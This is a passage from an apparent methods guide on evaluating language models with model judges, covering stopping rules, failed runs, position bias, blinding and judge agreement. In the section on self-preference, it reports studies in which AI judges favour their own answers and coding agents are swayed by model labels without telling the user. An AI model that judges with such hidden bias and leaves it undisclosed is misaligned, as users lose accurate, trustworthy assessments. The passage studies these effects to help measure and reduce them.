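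Once the numbers of questions and runs are fixed, the user has to stick to them. Suppose A and B are equally reliable, but the user tests for a difference after every 40 questions and stops as soon as a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm finds a difference. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14% over five checks and about 19% over ten. Collecting more data after the final test finds no difference, in the hope that a later test will, raises the risk in the same way.

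Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. A small study can detect only a large gap, so studies that stop early tend to be those where chance made the gap look bigger than it is.

The user can still check the results early if the plan sets the number of checks and the threshold before the comparison starts. One method uses a stricter threshold at every check. With five checks, a false-positive risk of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall risk near 5%. Stopping for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as an exhausted budget, doesn't create this bias.

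### Runs that fail

Some runs end without a usable answer, and the way an evaluator handles them can favour one model. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, repeats a run if the infrastructure fails, for example through a server error, a used-up quota or a missing response. It counts a completed but malformed response as a failure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using each run's log to identify problems such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment.

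Runs that hit a time or length limit are harder to classify, because the record may not show whether the server was slow or the model couldn't finish. Singh and Vempati repeated runs that timed out, whereas Kelly and colleagues scored an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit before giving it. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran 55 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 of Claude Opus 5.5 and two of Grok 4.6 because they hit a limit on steps or length. If the models hit those limits because they were stuck, the reruns gave some of them extra chances on their hardest tasks.

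Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because their questions are harmless. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its chance of 16 successes from 67.4% to 63.0%. The rule matters for some scores but has little effect on the ranking. When Kelly and colleagues recalculated the ranking with every refusal, cut-off answer and software error counted as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

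In the running example, the user could repeat runs only after a documented server or network error, with the same retry limit for both models. A refusal would stay in the data as an answer without a made-up reference, but the user would report refusals separately, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect. If a question can't be completed for one model, dropping it for both keeps the comparison on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues did this when five GPT-4.1 requests for one problem returned nothing, and no model's score changed by more than 0.72 points.

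The user should also show how much the missing runs could change the result. In an invented example, 50 of B's 1,000 runs never produce an answer, and 170 of the other 950 contain a made-up reference. The rate among completed runs is 17.9%. The rate across all 1,000 runs would be 17% if none of the missing answers had contained a made-up reference and 22% if all of them had. That five-point range is as wide as the gap between A and B, so the user would need to find out why the runs failed before drawing a conclusion.

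## Balancing the order of candidates

Besides counting made-up references, the user wants to know which model gives better answers overall. The user pairs A's first answer to each question with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on, and asks a judge to pick the better answer in each of the 1,000 pairs. One answer has to come first in the prompt, and the judge may show *position bias*, a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears. This bias also affects models under test when they choose among the options of a multiple-choice question.

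### How often the order decides the verdict

The usual check is to show the judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, it has chosen a different model each time.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and asked four judge models to pick the better summary in each pair, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order of the two summaries flipped the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found inconsistency rates of 25%, 44% and 76% in three smaller judges on 1,120 pairs. These rates also count pairs that the judge called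 a tie in only one order. A judge with no position bias would still average at most 67%, the rate for choosing among win, loss and tie at random, so the order must have influenced the judge at 76%.

Some flips happen by chance, and Zarei and colleagues estimated how many by repeating prompts unchanged. GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts on identical prompts and 45% to 47% when the summaries swapped places, so nearly all of its flips after a swap came from the order. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15% of its verdicts on identical prompts and 21% to 26% after a swap, so more than half of its flips after a swap could be chance.

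Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges compared answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The first answer won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 59% with GPT-4.1-mini, though the 59% could easily be chance. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the favoured position also depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for position bias measured with one layout may therefore be in the wrong direction for another.

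These effects are large compared with the differences that researchers usually look for. *Ask Which, Not How Good* compared 12 systems with the same baseline in both orders and found that the candidate placed first had an average advantage of 8.6 points, which rose to 25 points for the most affected system. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points.

### When the model under test chooses

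The order of the options can raise or lower a model's score on multiple-choice questions in the same way. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The small model Phi-3-mini answered "A" in all four rotations of the options. That was correct only when heat came first, as it did in the original order, so a test that used only that order would have marked the model correct.

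Position bias can distort a comparison even if both models see the same questions. In an invented example, two models each know the answer to 60% of the questions. When unsure, one picks the first option and the other picks the last. If the right answer comes first on 20% of the questions and last on 40%, with the same shares among the questions each model doesn't know, the models will score 68% and 76%. If each question had four options and the right answer came equally often in each position, both would score 70%.

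*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) measures position bias by putting the right answer in the same place on every question, then repeating the test for each of the other places. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) instead shuffles the options, compares accuracy before and after, and counts how often the model chooses each letter.

Counting how often a system chooses each letter can reveal a problem that isn't visible in its accuracy. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions about scientific literature scored 84% but chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Since D was also the last option, testing a single order couldn't show whether the system favoured the letter D or the last position. Voting over several orders corrected four answers and raised the score to 92%, though the system still chose D 20 times. Fifty questions are too few to estimate the gain precisely.

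Finding no position bias on an easy test is weak evidence that a model has none, because a model that knows nearly all the answers rarely needs to guess. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment that tried every order of the options on four models, in which the bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

### What the average of two orders means

Suppose a judge would prefer A's answer in 60% of pairs if order had no effect, and being shown first raises a candidate's chance of winning by 15 percentage points (all figures in this part are invented). A then wins 75% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second. If each order is used equally often, A wins 60% overall, so balancing the order removes the error.

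Suppose that in 40% of pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first. In the other 60% it compares the answers properly and prefers A 70% of the time. When A comes first, it wins the 40% plus 70% of the other 60%, which is 82% of all pairs. When A comes second, it wins only 42%. The mean of the two orders is 62%, which is 8 points below the 70% A wins when the judge compares the answers properly.

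Balancing has stopped the order from favouring either model, but it can't recover the judgments that the order replaced. The pairs decided by order split evenly between the models, which pulls the result towards 50%. A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 12, and detecting the smaller lead takes nearly three times as many pairs.

The two win rates alone don't show which description of the judge is right. A third possibility is that position shifts the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use this assumption and show that judging in both orders then separates the preference from the position bias, while one order leaves them mixed together. The estimate of A's true share depends on the assumption:

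| Assumed effect of first place | Estimate if the orders give 75% and 45% | Estimate if they give 82% and 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed number of percentage points | 60% | 62% |
| Adds a fixed amount to the log-odds | 61% | 64% |
| Decides a fixed share of pairs outright | 64% | 70% |

The plain mean is the easiest figure to defend if reported as the judge's preference averaged over both orders. Statisticians have long included order effects in models of paired comparisons, and *DIAL* (2026) applies that approach to language-model judges. Anyone who reports a corrected figure should also give the plain mean and state the assumption behind the correction.

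### Random order, both orders and Latin squares

Flipping a coin to set the order of each pair and judging the pair once takes the fewest judgments, 1,000 in the running example. The coin may not split the orders evenly, which matters most when there are few pairs or the position effect is large. With 20 pairs, A could come first in 14. The judge that picks A 75% of the time when A is first and 45% when A is second would then put A at 66% instead of 60%. With 1,000 pairs, an uneven split will rarely move the result by as much as a percentage point.

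The user can get an exactly equal split with no extra work by shuffling a list with 500 entries for "A first" and 500 for "B first". The order still has to be random, because an equal split can coincide with another difference between the questions. If A came first on every history question and B on every science question, a position effect could look like a difference between subjects. The five runs per question don't divide evenly, so the user could put A first in three runs on a random half of the questions and in two runs on the rest.

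Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments to 2,000. It balances the order within each pair, and it is the only one of these methods that shows which verdicts change when the answers are swapped. If judgments are expensive, a compromise is to judge all the pairs once in a balanced random order and a random 200 of them again in the reverse order, for 1,200 in total.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of candidates, from 24 for four candidates to more than 3.6 million for ten. A *Latin square* needs only as many orders as there are candidates and puts each candidate in each place once. For four candidates, the simplest version rotates the list: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. But B comes right after A in three of these four orders, so B's scores will be too low if A's answers are strong and the judge marks down answers that follow strong ones.

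A *Williams square* also balances which candidate follows which. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every candidate in each place once and directly after each of the others once. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) analyses this design for even numbers of candidates, where one square is enough. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to arrange ten approaches to therapy in ten orders. Each model received each order three times for each of 15 cases, for a total of 450 runs per model.

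#### Scores on a scale

Position bias can also affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, because a prompt that describes what each score means gives the judge a list to choose from. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six judges with a five-point scale. They listed the scores in ten orders, five rotations of 1 to 5 and five of 5 to 1, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the first position 12% of the time and the last 31%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%.

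The ten orders require ten times as many judgments as one, but a few of them give most of the benefit. For the judges whose agreement with human ratings improved, three orders achieved about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five achieved about 85%. Judges agreed with human ratings about as well with ten random orders as with ten balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Agreement was higher with the balanced orders than with ten repeats of the same order in 8 of the 12, mostly for strongly biased judges, so changing the order helped beyond the effect of repetition.

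Agreement averaged over many answers can hide changes in which candidate ranks first. In the same study, changing the order of the scores changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts. Anyone using such scores to pick the best of several answers should therefore vary the order, even if the overall correlation looks stable.

### What to do with a flipped verdict

The judge described earlier picks A 82% of the time in one order and 42% in the other. Over 1,000 pairs, it picks A in both orders on 420, picks B in both on 180, and changes its choice with the order on 400. The overall result depends on how the user handles those 400 pairs.

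Giving each model half a win when the orders disagree puts A at 62%, the same as the mean of the two orders. *Before the Action* (2026) averages the two verdicts this way, on a scale that also allows slight preferences. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random in such cases. Random selection makes sense in a tournament, where one candidate has to advance, but in an estimate it adds noise without changing the average result.

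Leaving out the flipped pairs gives A a 70% win rate. That figure is right only if the judge would have favoured A just as often on those pairs. There is some reason to doubt this, because Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency roughly tripled when the candidates were closer in quality. If most of the 400 are close calls, 70% overstates A's lead. However, Zarei and colleagues found that flipped pairs were barely more similar in wording or structure than the rest, although all their pairs were fairly similar.

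Counting a flipped pair as a tie keeps the most information, as long as ties are reported separately. For example, the user could report that the judge consistently chose A on 42% of pairs and B on 18%, and gave no stable verdict on 40%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model can then give a single summary figure.

A second judge can settle some of the flipped pairs, but it has a position bias of its own, so it should also see them in both orders, which takes 800 more judgments. If it also flips on 40% of these pairs, 160 remain unsettled, and more will if the same pairs are hard for both judges. The choice of judge also affects the result. Zarei and colleagues measured agreement between their judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.29 to 0.52. The user should choose the second judge before seeing which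 model it would help.

Asking the first judge again reduces chance variation, but only mixing the order of the candidates balances its position bias. Yagubyan estimates that, with candidates in random order, a majority vote needs 11 judgments on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict from 50. The pairs in that study were very close, so easier comparisons should need fewer judgments.

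### Letting the judge call a tie

A judge that has to pick a winner can't report a tie. Suppose it picks A in 60% of pairs. It may prefer A in 60% and B in 40%, or it may prefer A in 20%, rate the other 80% as equal, and split those evenly. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, however many the user collects.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited an earlier study that had forced models to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that GPT-4o valued some nationalities above others. They compared 11 countries in every possible pair, in both orders, and repeated each comparison three times. GPT-4o again produced a ranking on a four-point scale that required a preference. When the scale included a fifth, neutral point in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time, and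 all 11 countries got the same score.

The ranking persisted when the order was balanced, so swapping the countries would not have exposed the problem. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat the countries equally in every situation, since a model may call lives equal when given that option and still favor one country when forced to choose. But the forced choices are not evidence that GPT-4o would express such a preference if it could answer neutrally. The experiment covers one model and one kind of question.

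Letting a judge answer "equal" can make it less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to the prompt, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts rose in six of their eight settings. Judges often called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. When the article came first in the prompt, GPT-5-mini's complete reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but its total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. In the same setting, DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement rose from 53% to 70% even though it almost never chose "equal", so the extra option had changed how it chose between the two summaries.

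Disagreement fell when the judges also assessed each summary separately before comparing the two on four criteria, such as factual consistency and fluency. With both this step and the "equal" option, disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than with neither, using the same criteria. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and answered "equal" both times in 51% to 67%. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, since one that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to show whether the new verdicts were also more accurate.

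In the running example, an "equal" option suits the question of whether readers would notice a difference between A and B. A forced choice is reasonable if a company must pick one anyway, but the size of the win doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

### Biases that survive a balanced order

A judge that answers "yes" chooses a place in the list of options, a word and a verdict all at once. Balancing the order deals only with the place. Huang, whose study of moral dilemmas also revealed the drift in Sonnet 4.6, used 1.35 million runs on ten models to separate the three:

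1. Ask whether the model approves of an action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other.
2. Ask each question with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. The part of the bias that reverses with the order comes from position. The part that stays comes from the word or the verdict.
3. Replace the words with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Vary the question, the meaning of the letters and the printed order independently, which gives eight versions. A remaining preference for the affirmative answer, whatever its letter or place, is *verdict attachment*.

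Huang reports each bias on a scale from −1 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the simple comparison of "approve" and "oppose" gave −0.91. The second step split this score into −0.70 for a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 for a pull towards the option printed last. The model's verdict attachment was close to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. On the yes-or-no questions its bias was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed an ordinary balanced check. With neutral labels its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). It gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time across questions where a model with settled views would give it half the time. The difference may arise because a pull towards affirming and a pull towards the word "no" cancel out in a yes-or-no question. Changing the printed order does not remove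 either pull.

The size of this hidden bias depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. In another test, Huang asked about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 with three sets of labels, and all three intervals included zero. The +0.42 is therefore good evidence of a bias on one kind of question, but not of a general tendency to say yes.

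The same problem could affect the count of made-up references. If the user asks "Does this answer contain a made-up reference?", a judge that tends to say yes will raise the rate for both models. To check for this, the user can ask about a sample of answers again in the form "Are all the references in this answer real?" and see whether the verdicts agree. Alternatively, the user can let the judge state its conclusion in its own words and have a second model classify it. When the models in Huang's study answered the dilemmas this way, 97.5% of the responses committed to a course of action, and models from two different companies agreed on 99.3% of the classifications.

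### The checks to report

A reader needs three figures to see how much the order mattered. For the invented judge above, they would be:

| Check | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Results by order | A's win rate when it comes first, and when it comes second | 82% and 42% |
| First-place rate | Share of all judgments that choose the first answer, with the orders balanced | 70% |
| Flip rate | Share of pairs where the judge chooses the same place in both orders | 40% |

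A judge can pick the first candidate 50% of the time, as an unbiased judge would, and still flip many of its verdicts when the order is reversed. When Zarei and colleagues put the summaries before the article, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 11% of pairs and whichever came second on 12%. Its first-place rate was almost exactly 50%, although 24% of its verdicts flipped. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how many flips to expect from chance alone.

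The report should define the flip rate, because researchers use the term differently. Yagubyan's 13.6% is the average share of 50 repeated judgments that went against the majority, so it isn't comparable with the 24% to 53% in Zarei and colleagues' study. If the judge could call a tie, the report should also state how often the judge named the same winner in both orders, called a tie in both, and called a tie in only one.

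With three or more candidates, the user should also test a few orders outside the original design. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a check misses the same order effects as the set of orders it is based on. For example, if B was at a disadvantage because it followed A in most of the original orders, a check on those orders could miss this.

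## Scoring without knowing which model answered

Blinded scoring withholds whatever could lead a judge to treat the two models differently. Without it, a judge who distrusts Model B could check its references more closely than Model A's, even if the order of the answers is balanced.

### What to hide, and from whom

The model's name is the obvious thing to hide, but other information can bias a score too.

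| Information | How it could bias the score |
|---|---|
| Model name | A judge expects better work from a model with a good reputation |
| Arm | A judge who sees that the prompt asked for references searches harder for false ones |
| Hypothesis | A judge who knows what the user expects to find settles doubtful cases that way |
| Earlier scores | A second judge drifts towards the first judge's verdict |

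Judges usually need to see the question, but its wording can reveal which arm an answer came from. If one arm adds a request for references, the judge should see the question without that line.

The same information has to stay hidden from anyone else whose decisions affect the scores, including whoever settles disagreements and whoever decides which failed runs to exclude. Suppose two judges disagree about 80 of A's 1,000 answers and 80 of B's (invented figures). An adjudicator who knew which model was which, and settled every dispute in A's favor and against B, would create a gap of eight percentage points between two equal models. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two annotators differed by at least three points on 17 of 180 responses. These went to an adjudicator who could not see the model, the experimental condition or the automated score. However, the adjudicator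 was one of the study's authors and so knew the hypothesis.

Model judges also need to be blinded, and a prompt assembled by software can contain more than the evaluator intended. For example, a file name such as "modelB_run3" can reveal which model answered. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports an audit that found information in a judge prompt that no human rater had received. The researchers removed it and had the same judges rescore the same responses so that they could compare the two sets of scores.

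### When a program does the scoring

A scoring step needs no blinding if a fixed program does it without using the model's name. If the task is to write code that sorts a list, for example, a test that runs the code gives the same result whichever model wrote it. Similarly, a database lookup can check whether there is an article with the title, authors and year given in a reference.

People still make decisions before and after the program runs. They choose the tests, and tests written after reading A's answers may suit A's habits. They also choose the databases, decide how closely a title must match, and handle lookups that time out or books that no catalogue lists. This manual work can change the result a good deal, as Naboulsi's hand check of citations did. The user should therefore fix the matching rules in advance, and anyone who checks unresolved cases by hand should see a code instead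 of the model's name.

### What a name does to a score

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) measured how model names affect judgments by attaching false ones. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts without names, with the true names, and with two sets of swapped names.

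Claude picked its own post as the best of the three 47% of the time without names, 60% with the true names, and 18% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini picked its own post 45% of the time without names, 11% under its own name, and 51% under Claude's. Across the study, false names shifted these preference shares by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by up to 12 points.

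The study has only ten titles and gives no uncertainty intervals. All three names also changed at once, so a post could lose votes because a rival got a better name. But the posts stayed the same, so differences in their quality can't explain swings of 40 points.

When labels name well-known models, it is hard to tell whether a judge favours itself or a brand. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". To avoid differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

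For each judge, Chae and colleagues paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored about equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection under both labels. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, while the true source made a difference of only 0.02 points. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a second test with 90 research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score.

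A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal this influence. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a spreadsheet with four answers to each question and asked them to pick the best. One model had written all four answers, but a column attributed each to a different model, and the researchers shuffled these labels before every run. An agent that ignored the labels would have picked each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%.

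Betley and colleagues then had another model check whether the agents had told the user about a possible bias or their use of the labels. It found no such disclosure in 250 runs per agent on each of two datasets. The check did not cover the agents' private reasoning, which may have disclosed more. Asking the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The user can get the same protection more simply by deleting the label column before giving the judge the file.

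### Self-preference without names

Hiding names does much less to reduce *self-preference*, a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. They measured self-preference by subtracting the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing better answers does not in itself raise a model's self-preference score.

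On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was similar, at 1.26, when judges ranked answers without any scoring criteria.

The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 questions with every answer labelled with its model's name. Showing the names slightly reduced self-preference on these questions, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 (a change of −0.09, interval −0.15 to −0.04). Most of this self-preference must therefore come from something in the answers themselves.

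The average of 1.22 may overstate how much judges favour their own answers. Ranks add up to a fixed total, so a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other answers down, and the models that wrote those answers then seem to rate themselves more generously by comparison. If the loss is spread evenly over the other seven answers, this inflates the average by a seventh, and the corrected figure is about 1.07. The measure also can't show whether a judge recognises its own writing or simply likes the kind of answer it tends to write. It doesn't show which judges are right either, because the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete.

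Chae and colleagues' experiment seems to point the other way. In their unlabelled condition, self-preference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each selection was. It fell to zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. With all ten included, the effect was also not significant in a statistical model that let self-preference vary between judges. The results probably differ because these selections contained no prose by the models. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a statistical signature alone may not be enough to produce self-preference.

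The signature is far stronger in ordinary text. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited a test in which people chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A classifier based only on word use identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a description.

A simple formula based on each description's length and source also predicted which description people preferred almost as well as a trained judge model that had the text, video frames and sound, scoring 65.8 out of 100 compared with 66.8. When people preferred the description from the system that usually lost, trained judges still picked the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. Removing the systems' names does very little to blind a judge that has learned to associate a style with winning.

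### Disguising the style

If an answer's style reveals which model wrote it, an evaluator could try to disguise that style. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with five judge models and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained why, so the researchers could tell whether a judge favored its own wrong answers. They showed every judge each pair of answers in both orders and dropped the verdicts that changed with the order.

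The researchers first replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often, and favoured them less often when they were wrong. The new words might have made the answers worse, so the researchers checked how the same edits affected judges that had written neither answer. Those judges changed their verdicts much less. Human raters also compared 500 examples and found the original and edited versions equal in quality.

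For a more thorough disguise, the judge next paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This increased self-preference. Mahbub and Feng attribute the increase to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. A model uses the same beliefs to answer questions and to judge answers, and paraphrasing doesn't change them. A paraphrase by an unrelated model might have a different effect, but it couldn't remove this kind of agreement either.

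Likewise, if Model B in the running example invents an article because it sounds plausible, a judge from the same family may find it plausible too. Looking the article up in a database avoids relying on the judge's memory.

Removing style can also remove quality. Clear structure and a suitable length help readers, and a paraphrase can make a muddled answer clear or introduce a mistake. When Yang and colleagues trained a judge to ignore length and source, its score fell to 50.5, close to guessing. They acknowledge that the training may have removed real signs of quality along with the shortcut. If some of the seven systems won more often because they wrote better descriptions, a judge that favors them based on their record is partly right.

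How much to disguise therefore depends on what the user is measuring. If the user is counting made-up references, a program can extract every reference from the answers, put them all in one format and give the judge only that list. This removes nearly all of the style without changing which references are scored. If the user is measuring which answer people prefer, style is part of what those people are judging, so the user should remove only names and other direct giveaways.

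### How steady one judge is, and how far judges differ

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether a pinned judge at temperature zero gives the same verdict every time, using four judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge evaluated the same saved answers from ten models ten times, on up to three widely used tests. In Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. In MT-Bench, it gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

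In this study, the *flip rate* is the chance that a judge gives different verdicts when run twice on the same comparison with the answers in the same order.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |

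Most verdicts never changed. With Gemini on Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 12.5% of comparisons, and on those comparisons two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These were probably close calls, though an ambiguous prompt could also make the verdict change.

The changes mostly cancelled out in the overall results. With every judge, each of the ten models stayed on the same side of the reference model in all ten runs, and the same model came first. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five also contained the same models every time. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs, because several models were nearly tied.

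Changing the judge altered the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently from Sonnet 4.5, and about 13 differently from Sonnet 4.6. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on only about one pair. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings one might expect, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above the open model Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, which may be self-preference.

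The study has several limitations. The platform may have returned some saved verdicts instead of new ones, which would make judges look more consistent than they are, some perhaps more than others. About 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have treated these differently. The reference answer always came first, so a preference for one position would not have averaged out. Ayyagari also did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so Haiku's low flip rate shows that it is consistent but not that it is correct.

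Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge and judges from at least two model families. For a verdict with two possible outcomes, the variance from rerunning the judge is half the flip rate. With a flip rate of 5% and 1,000 pairs, this variance gives a standard error of √(0.025/1,000), or about half a percentage point, which is small next to the other uncertainties in the user's comparison. The user could therefore rerun a random 200 pairs five times to measure the flip rate and spend the rest of the budget on a second judge. Rerunning every pair five times helps more when the models are nearly tied or when the verdicts on individual questions matter.

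Using more judges doesn't guarantee a better result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare unlabelled answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Three model judges then made the same comparisons and generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on how the other three ranked.

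The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure agreement. It is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Averaged over five criteria, tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers highly although the physicians had placed them last. Combining the three judges gave −0.07. These values are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes tau by 0.33. They are still a good reason to compare a model panel's rankings with people's before trusting the panel.

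### Carrying out blinded scoring

The user can now put the scoring together as follows:

1. Write a rubric that covers the doubtful cases, and try it on exploratory answers. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), human raters first scored five practice questions and had to reach 80% agreement with expert ratings before they could continue.
2. Give every answer a random code, and have someone who doesn't score keep the list that links codes to models.
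3. Remove giveaway text by fixed rules that apply to both models. Answers may name their own model, and each model may have a habitual greeting or layout. Keep the originals, and leave the references as they are.
4. Mix the answers from both models and all arms in one shuffled list.
5. Have two judges score every answer independently, and send disagreements to a third who sees neither the names nor the first two scores.

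Each judge has to score both models because judges differ in how strict they are. In Ayyagari's study, the average MT-Bench score varied by nearly two points out of ten between judges. If one judge scored all of model A's answers and another scored all of model B's, a gap like that would look like a difference between the models.

Model judges should also belong to neither A's model family nor B's. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models score one another's answers without names. On TruthfulQA, a test with known answers, accuracy correlated at 0.90 with the scores from other models and at 0.54 with the models' scores for themselves.

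#### Reporting agreement

The share of answers on which two judges agree can be misleading when one verdict is much more common. If each judge finds a made-up reference in 15% of answers, two judges who flagged answers at random would agree 74.5% of the time (0.15² + 0.85²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree on 92% of the answers (an invented figure), kappa is 0.175/0.255, or 0.69. The user should report both the percentage agreement and kappa, calculated from the scores the judges gave before anyone settled their disagreements.

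Experts can disagree often even in a carefully designed study. When two physicians in Feng, Patel and colleagues' study compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five criteria and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. With agreement this low, an average over many judgments can still be informative, but one physician's judgment of one pair is weak evidence of which answer is better.

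#### Checking a model judge against people

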